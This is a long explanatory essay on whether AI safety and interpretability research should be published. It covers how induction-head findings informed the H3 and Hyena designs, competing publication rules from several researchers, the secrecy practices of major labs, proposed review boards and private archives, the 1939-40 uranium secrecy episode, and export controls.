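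Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended H3 into a longer chain of the same two operations. They too chose their test tasks from interpretability research, and they cited Anthropic's paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. In their acknowledgments, they credit research on the inner mechanisms of Transformers with making the work possible. A Hyena model with 335 million weights matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as well-tuned attention.

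### How much the safety work contributed

Interpretability research probably gave these designs a useful test and a modest head start. S4D scored a respectable 86% on associative recall, and only the induction test showed how far it fell short.

But Fu and colleagues took the parts of H3 from earlier work, mainly on state space models and linear attention, another substitute for attention that takes less compute. Much of the practical gain came from FlashConv, their faster code for the Fourier transforms that H3 needs in training, which they called critical for reaching billions of weights. FlashConv did not draw on interpretability research. DeepMind had already used associative recall to test a neural network's memory in 2014, so people trying to replace attention would probably have tried something similar before long.

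The table also shows that H3's design mattered little once a model had some real attention layers. Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity. With two attention layers each, its lead was only 0.2, and both beat the ordinary Transformer, even though Gated State Spaces had almost completely failed the induction test.

Developers have since adopted this kind of mixture. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine a few attention layers with many layers of Mamba-2, a newer state space design. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that they produce text faster than Transformers of similar size. An earlier NVIDIA model with 56 billion weights has 54 Mamba-2 layers and 10 attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi Linear also replaces most of its attention layers with a kind that needs less computation.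 Some people who discussed H3 in 2023 were too dismissive in doubting that such designs would ever matter. It is unknown whether the leading closed models use them.

H3 is an ancestor of these models, but several steps back. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, says H3 closed most of the gap to attention but still had the weakness that A, B, C and D stay the same whatever the model reads. Tri Dao, who had helped design H3, and Albert Gu fixed this in December 2023 with Mamba, in which each token changes how much of the state the model keeps. They also tested Mamba on induction. After reading their paper, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete side effects on capabilities. He still thought interpretability deserved little of the credit, but he had become less sure that frontier models would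 never benefit.

Hyena's reported 20% saving in training computation is a 1.25x gain, equal to about two and a half months of ordinary software progress. Even if nobody would have found Hyena without the interpretability papers, that saving could have brought a given capability forward by roughly two and a half months at most. This limit doesn't cover Hyena's much larger speedups on long texts, which matter more for running models than for training them.

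### Case by case, or almost nothing

The H3 paper alarmed some safety researchers and led Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to write a guide in 2023 on when to publish interpretability work. They saw three ways such work could advance AI capabilities. A finding could directly improve models, inspire someone else's design as it had with H3, or give engineers better tools for checking whether a model has learned something. They weighed these risks against the usual benefits of publishing, such as getting criticism from outsiders and making it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

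Their answer was to ask, for each project, how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. They gave rough guidance:

- Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can change how developers design or train models.
- Methods that only detect what a model represents carry less.
- Another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sharing a risky result first with a few trusted people, then perhaps on a specialist forum, and only later in a public paper or at a conference. They also warned that a few results matter far more than the rest, so a researcher who has published five minor findings without harm has learned little about whether the sixth is safe to publish. Their example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Understanding it might make models much easier to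 interpret and also cut the cost of Transformers tenfold, equal to more than two years of ordinary software progress.

Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that interpretability researchers should be ready to stop publishing, but he thought anyone who wants AI researchers to keep secrets should start with the blatant capabilities research that is routinely published, long before turning to interpretability. He guessed in 2023 that interpretability was not close to insights that would improve models much, and that secrecy would hold back a field that needed to grow. He also expected that if the field succeeded, it would stumble on serious capability gains before it made AI safe. It would have to go private before then, ideally as a network across organizations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use the results to build stronger models.

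Soares's plan is difficult to carry out because it's hard to recognize when that point has come. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that researchers increasingly use interpretability findings to edit and steer models, not just explain them. It also finds that models built to be interpretable usually do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. So the field is becoming more useful, but there's little sign yet that understanding models is a more efficient way to improve them than trial and error.

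In 2024 Tamsin Leake, another safety researcher, asked people to stop publishing almost all ideas and research about AI, including interpretability. She argued that alignment has to succeed before capabilities research does, and that far more people work on capabilities. A finding that helps both therefore helps capabilities research more, however small the effect. She made exceptions for writing that improves people's judgment and for some theory about what goals an AI should have. She conceded that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately, and advised them to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

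One argument against withholding this research is based on the relative sizes of the two fields. At least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this made their work half as fast, safety research would slow by 50%.

Leake objected that safety work can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, and gave RLHF as her example. The arithmetic can include this. Let R be the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher, and let k be how much a safety researcher's published work speeds up capabilities, compared with the work of one capabilities researcher. Let s be the share of its speed that safety research loses through silence. Someone who wants safety to finish first should favor publishing if

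(1 − s) × (1 + k/R) < 1

With R = 10 and s = 0.5, publishing is better unless k is above 10, which means safety researchers would have to be ten times as good at advancing capabilities as the people trying to do it. That seems very unlikely on average. If not publishing slows safety research by only 10%, k needs to be only about 1.1, and Leake's position becomes much more reasonable. The 50% in the reply was an assumption, and a field that shared its work privately would slow down less.

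The calculation also concerns the case where a whole field stops publishing. It leaves out the rare paper with a huge effect, which Hobbhahn and Chan's advice is meant to catch. Head counts are also less informative now that AI does part of the research.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, doubted Leake's premise for another reason. He argued that AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so they ignore most of them and value knowing which ones work. On this view, a blog post speculating about attention gives away very little, and much less than a table like the one for H3, which shows a working design and its scores.

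### Sharing what models can do

Information about what models can do raises a separate problem, since nobody can learn how to build anything from a test score. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues for sharing such information, partly because it could correct developers who underestimate their own models. For example, a lab that wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use may rely on tests that the model can recognize. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

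He also put numbers on his argument that investment now uses up easy gains that would otherwise come later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and that a day later mattered about twice as much as a day now. The loss from faster progress now and the gain from slower progress later would then cancel out (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0), before counting the benefits of better information.

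Christiano also granted that better evaluations could show researchers what to fix. He considered this a small effect in 2023, because language models had improved mostly through scale and general efficiency rather than through knowledge of their particular weaknesses.

That reply is weaker today because developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A hard benchmark gives developers a target, and if its questions are public, they can also train on them. There are signs that developers use benchmarks this way. Open models appear closer to closed ones on tests with public questions than on tests with private questions, and the only test on which Epoch AI saw no recent speedup was one developers had not been training toward.

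An evaluator can avoid most of this by publishing the scores and keeping the questions private. Christiano's organization withheld more in its first report on GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, leaving out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. He thought it should eventually share much more. The transcripts would help outsiders check its conclusions, but a working agent design would help developers directly.

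### Safety research that stays inside labs

Labs also withhold safety research that has no obvious link to capabilities, though their staff disagree about how much. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several accounts from 2025 and earlier. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had not published most of its safety work and should do more to release it. Gao said OpenAI had published most of its research relevant to the risk of human extinction. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to that risk.

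French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen mostly saw work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was talking about extinction. Adler's account is harder to reconcile with Gao's, though Gao acknowledged that he might be better than most colleagues at ignoring pressure.

In 2024 a critic complained that a very large team at Anthropic had published only about five safety papers that year. Several of the company's founders had said in interviews that it published its safety research, but the critic could find no formal commitment to do so. Someone familiar with the company's explanation replied that few employees had both the knowledge and the authority to approve papers that were probably harmless, so papers were delayed. Others pointed out that some safety work, such as a list of ways to get past a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish.

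Labs may also withhold safety research for commercial reasons. A lab may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may prefer not to announce a safety method that it finds too expensive to use. The online post suggests that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished safety research. It also describes a 2025 study in which people at self-driving car companies called safety data a competitive advantage, which shows that the commercial motive exists in a neighboring industry. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't tell which problems the labs have already solved, so they may repeat that work or neglect a problem because they wrongly assume a lab is handling it.

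Sharing between companies could reduce the duplication. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for fixing the problems. Sharing those methods would help with safety, but if a method also improves models, sharing it would give that improvement to the competitors best able to use it.

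Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, gave the fullest public account of how the company decides. Answering the reader who had asked about the line in 2023, he said Anthropic does not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and it sends difficult cases to a formal review. He declined to say what the company considers safe, because he thought discussing it in detail would be irresponsible.

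This is a better policy than sorting papers by category, since the research on induction heads was alignment science and still helped someone design a more efficient model. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows it, because a lab that also weighed its commercial interests would publish and withhold much the same papers. Olah's description also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing everything that passes.

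### One paper under each rule

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2025) studied how induction heads form during training, using a simplified Transformer and a very small learning task. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space as they change. They found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head, and that the time until it appears grows with the square of the text's length.

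A developer might be able to use the last result to speed up training, but the saving would be tiny. If the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the text length, a model that first trains on texts a quarter as long would form it in a sixteenth of the time. But in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, induction heads formed within about the first 5 billion tokens of training, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion. If the two cases are comparable, even forming the circuit immediately would save less than a tenth of a percent of the run.

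Predicting when a model will acquire an ability would help safety evaluators know when to look for it. The paper does this only for one simple circuit in a toy model, so the immediate safety benefit is small too.

| Rule | What it implies for this paper |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's categories | Publish, because interpretability is alignment science |
| Olah's weighing | Probably publish, since the benefit is modest and the risk close to zero |
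| Hobbhahn and Chan | Publish, perhaps after asking a few experienced people, because it concerns how networks learn |
| Soares | Publish for now, and worry about optimizers first |
| Leake | Keep it private, since it could help capabilities a little |
| Arithmetic on the size of the field | Publish, because silence costs safety researchers more |

Only Leake's rule would block the paper, even though the gain is too small for any developer to notice. The answer would change if the team had added an experiment showing that training on short texts before long ones cut the cost of training a large model by a sixth. That 1.2x gain would be worth about two months of progress, and a developer could copy the schedule in an afternoon. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's rule, the team would then show the experiment to a few trusted readers before publishing it, and Soares would class it as capabilities research.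 The team could still publish the proof without the experiment, although a careful reader might think of trying the schedule.

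## What labs withhold in practice, and why

Anthropic is the only large developer with a standing policy of keeping capabilities research private because publishing it would speed up AI. Its American competitors also keep their best training methods secret, mostly for business reasons, while several Chinese developers publish theirs. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. In the previous decade, big technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a newer study that found the industry was withholding key information.

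### Lab by lab

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (quoted in Wasil et al.). Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI had also consulted forecasters about whether the release would speed up its competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly would reduce that risk, but OpenAI released the model without the extra wait.

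In 2026 OpenAI published its mathematical results and its loss record, and Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. These show how good the models are, but not how to build one.

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made its publication rules much stricter. Google DeepMind held "strategic" papers for six months before release, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One researcher said they could not imagine Google publishing the Transformer paper now.

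Managers blocked other papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists among these papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models, comparisons that made Gemini look bad, and some work on weaknesses in other companies' systems, which managers feared would seem hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed, starting with its 2023 merger with Google Brain. DeepMind published the design of AlphaEvolve six weeks after the report, so the stricter rules did not stop every useful paper.

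The reason was still commercial in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis said that labs could no longer share some things as openly because "there's so much commercial pressure" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable. He also said that the decline of open research was one of the things slowing AI down, and that slower progress might be good. If he is right, companies protecting their profits are causing some of the delay that supporters of the rule want.

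Anthropic appears to have kept to its 2023 policy on training methods, and its cuts to METR's report went beyond that policy. It has been much more open about how to use its models. In November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. In June 2025 it described a research system in which one agent directs several others, a design anyone can build with a competitor's model, and reported that the system beat a single agent by about 90% on an internal test.

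For several years Meta published more detail about its models than any other large American developer. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models ran to about 90 pages and covered data, hardware failures and training settings. Meta released the next family, Llama 4, in April 2025 with its weights and a blog post. That July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. His letter was mainly about releasing models, so it is weak evidence of whether Meta will publish its methods.

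DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers still publish efficiency methods in enough detail for others to use. DeepSeek also put its R1 paper through peer review at *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. The published version included an estimate that the reasoning training had cost $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company published its work because secrecy gave only a short-lived advantage when a technology was changing so fast, and because publishing earned respect and attracted good staff.

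### How much AI startups publish

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a study of how much AI startups contribute to the scientific literature. They looked at 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or last author, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who led it. They found 2,077 such publications, including 688 preprints, according to Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*.

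Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the 317 companies (52.4%) had never led a paper. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations, while the other 135 that had published averaged about six papers each. In 2025 the 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, about 0.1%. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers.

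The team found no relationship between a company's valuation and the number of papers it had led (a correlation of 0.017). Investors don't seem to reward publishing, so a startup probably loses little funding by not publishing.

The study can't show how much useful research these companies are withholding. Many startups sell products built on other companies' models and may have no research to publish. The researchers acknowledge that they missed work that circulated only inside companies, as well as papers whose authors didn't disclose their employer. According to Grasso, many startups also announce results in blog posts, sometimes with code or data. The sample excludes Google and Meta because they are publicly traded. OpenAI's share of citations is also a poor measure of its current openness, since papers from its more open years have had longer to be cited.

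Grasso adds that the Chinese companies in the study published more consistently than the American ones. That fits the difference in how the two groups treat training methods, although the study counted papers on every AI topic.

### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

A lab might hide its training methods because it fears speeding up AI or because it wants to protect its business. Either motive would almost certainly lead to silence, so an outsider who considers them equally likely has no reason to change that view when the lab stays silent.

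Suppose the lab also hides a test on which its own model did badly. Perhaps one in twenty labs that worried only about speeding up AI would do that, compared with half of the labs that cared only about business. The odds of a commercial motive would then rise to 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but behavior is useful evidence only if one motive makes it much more likely than the other.

| What the lab does | A lab that fears acceleration | A lab that protects its business |
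|---|---|---|
| Shares a safety method that also improves models with a careful competitor | Sometimes | Rarely, unless the competitor pays |
| Delays a paper instead of withholding it for good | Until others have found the method | Until the method no longer gives it an advantage |
| Withholds a training method with no market value to the lab | Yes, if others could use it | No strong reason to |
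| Publishes tests that make its own models look bad | Yes | Reluctantly |
| Publishes capability gains that would bring in customers | No | Yes |

Delay in publishing is the weakest of these tests of a lab's motive. Others often find a method at about the time it stops giving its inventor an advantage, so a lab protecting its lead and a lab trying not to speed up AI might publish on the same day. A better test is a method with no commercial value to the lab that found it, such as a way to train across continents found by a lab with one large data center. But outsiders rarely learn that such a result exists.

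The evidence on Google suggests commercial motives for withholding research. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work showing that its own models performed worse than others. Publishing an unfavorable comparison of Gemini would hardly help anyone train a better model. The reason given to the Financial Times for withholding papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models was that they would look hostile, although withholding them could also protect users from attackers.

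*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a 2023 online post, interpreted DeepMind's behavior much more generously. Its author thought there was a good chance that the company was deliberately avoiding making advanced AI look exciting, citing AlphaStar, a StarCraft II-playing program that DeepMind could have promoted more. That may have been true when AlphaStar came out in 2019, years before the merger with Google Brain. But the author had to infer the motive from a lack of publicity, and DeepMind may simply have had no product to sell.

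The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Anthropic probably lost customers by not releasing the first Claude in 2022, so that decision is better evidence of a safety motive than its secrecy about training is. But its guide to building teams of agents improves what AI can do and encourages customers to buy more computation. Anthropic could reply that the guide only helps people use existing models. Still, the company has been most open where openness is good for business.

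Employees' contracts may discourage them from saying why a paper was blocked. In October 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain protested a clause that barred them for life from criticizing Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Google said it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts but not existing ones. British law protects employees who reveal crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety, but probably not those who reveal that a paper was held back to protect profits.

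An outside auditor could learn more by reading what staff wrote when they decided to withhold each paper. The audit would be most useful if the lab had to record its reasons before it knew how much the method was worth.

### Review boards, a questionnaire and a private archive

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed three procedures, adapted partly from biology, that would create some of these records. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists to remove key details from a paper on making a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers paused such experiments for about a year while officials reviewed the rules, and the journal Science eventually published the paper.

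Under the proposal, a lab team that found a way to halve the computation in a training run would contact a review board early, ideally before writing the paper. The board would include at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. It would skim the abstract, let harmless papers through, and study the rest within a fixed time, such as two weeks. This method would clearly go to full review, but Wasil and colleagues expected a lab to send only three to ten important decisions that far, so the work would be manageable.

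The team would then fill in a questionnaire about how much the work would speed up AI and intensify competition. By the earlier calculation, this 2x method would speed up AI by at most about 3.6 months if others needed a year to find it. Another question is how the lab would react if a different group released the method first. The lab would adopt it as soon as possible, which suggests that its competitors would too.

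The questionnaire also asks what would happen if every group published such work, how much this paper would help careless developers, and whether a partial release, such as showing the recipe only to selected safety researchers, would give most of the benefit. The team then proposes what to release, when, how, why and to whom. The board can recommend publishing all, part or none of it. Each lab would decide whether the recommendation is binding.

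If the board advises against publishing, the team still writes the paper. It encrypts the file, records the date, adds a short statement explaining why it held the work back, and stores everything in a private archive. The lab publishes the paper and the statement once another team publishes a sufficiently similar result. If nobody does so within a set period, the authors may publish anyway.

Suppose a lab archives a paper instead of publishing it, and Moonshot publishes the same method 14 months later. The lab can release its paper that week and prove that it found the method first. Other developers learn almost nothing new from the lab's paper, so archiving it delayed them by the full 14 months.

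Scientists found ways to prove priority without revealing a result centuries ago. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv", which he later rearranged into *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). A lab today could publish a hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but changing any word would change the hash, so the lab can later prove what it had written.

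These procedures have some weaknesses. Somebody has to decide whether two papers are similar enough, and the two teams will probably split the citations. Board members may fear annoying executives who want to publish. Staff may treat the questionnaire as a formality and invent reasons for a decision already made. Wasil and colleagues would let the board consider the company's commercial interests too, so its decisions alone would not show why the company withheld a paper.

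None of the five developers has publicly announced an archive of this kind, but labs do use parts of the proposal. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, and Conjecture sorted its information into secret, private and public. According to Chris Olah, Anthropic sends difficult cases to a formal review. DeepMind's newer review is the closest to a delay system, but the Financial Times' sources said it was meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

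### Why the rule is hard to keep alone

Researchers usually expect to share their methods. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at either of two leading AI conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Of these, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

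A high-level description of an efficiency method can give away most of its value, so the rule asks researchers to hide what most of those surveyed considered the minimum to share. But 59% also supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". That question didn't mention speeding up AI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before GPT-3. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and people who publish at conferences may value openness more than their colleagues do.

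In more recent interviews, one researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer", and others said it was why they left DeepMind. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) describes another series of departures this August. Staff blamed large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also thought that work on Gemini was displacing open-ended science. Researchers who move to OpenAI or Anthropic won't gain much freedom to publish training methods, so money probably mattered more than publishing to many of those who left.

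When Albergotti asked staff at top labs whether secrecy affects progress, a common answer was that people change jobs so quickly that labs might as well publish. Hassabis disagreed but gave no figures. Both views may be partly right, because job moves mostly spread methods among a few rich labs and do little for universities.

Even if nobody changes jobs, a large lab has trouble keeping a secret. If each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of letting it slip, the chance of a leak is about 39% when 100 people know it and about 92% when 500 do. Wasil and colleagues, who use this example, give 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks. Telling fewer people helps keep the secret but makes the method harder to use.

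Publishing also helps with hiring, as Liang argued. A famous lab needs that help less than a new one does, so the rule hurts new labs more.

Withholding a method can also achieve little if competitors are likely to publish it. Suppose five other developers each have an independent 20% chance of finding and publishing a method within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If three of the five also stop publishing, it falls to 36%. A developer that expects the others to publish anyway has little reason to give up the credit, but if it expects them to withhold the method, it can delay publication considerably by doing the same.

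A leading American lab's business interests mostly favor withholding this research. Universities, and companies that are trying to catch up, are more tempted to publish.

### Uranium research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the same problem just before the Second World War. In early 1939 they learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow and make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on February 2 and asked him to consider not publishing on the subject.

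Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, soon detected the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal to establish the date but asked it to delay printing them. Some British scientists were willing to cooperate. The Paris team, which had already published its own detection of the neutrons, replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported related work. On April 22 the Paris team published an estimate of 3.5 new neutrons per split, enough for a chain reaction. Two days later, two German chemists wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. The Columbia papers had also come out by then.

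The attempt failed because one strong group refused, even though only a handful of laboratories were involved and many of the researchers knew each other. In 1940, with Europe at war, the American physicist Gregory Breit organized a system that worked better. Journal editors sent uranium papers to a committee, which could ask the authors to delay publication. The journals kept each paper's date of receipt, which protected credit in much the same way as the archive that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Louis Turner's paper suggesting that uranium reactors could produce a new bomb material reached the Physical Review in 1940 and appeared in 1946.

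The secrecy may have helped the Allies. Fermi and Szilard withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German measurement wrongly suggested that it wouldn't, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the German error mattered, since cost also influenced the choice.

Stopping publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

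AI labs would find Breit's system hard to copy. Physicists published through a small number of journals whose editors could hold back a paper, whereas AI researchers can post a paper or code online within a day without an editor's approval. Governments at war also supported the physicists' secrecy, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it.

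### Export rules and published information

US export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a license to explain unpublished details of an advanced chip to a Chinese engineer, even if the engineer works in California. But the main regulations exempt information available to the public without restrictions, such as in a journal or on an open website. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions. If the company publishes the same unclassified details in a public paper, the engineer can generally read them without a license.

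Export controls exempt published information, and Wasil and colleagues warn that companies may publish to escape the controls. The exemption also makes it legally harder to share information with a few people than with everyone. A lab that gave its training recipe only to two careful competitors, one of them in London, would be exporting unpublished technology and would have to check whether it needed a license. It normally wouldn't have to check if it posted the recipe online. In practice the controls have mostly covered chips and chipmaking equipment, so a typical training method probably wouldn't need a license.

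In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including some of the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Sherwood News, officials cited national security, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. It restored them on July 1. The government could cut off access because Anthropic ran the models on computers the company controlled, but it could not have withdrawn a training method that people around the world had already downloaded.
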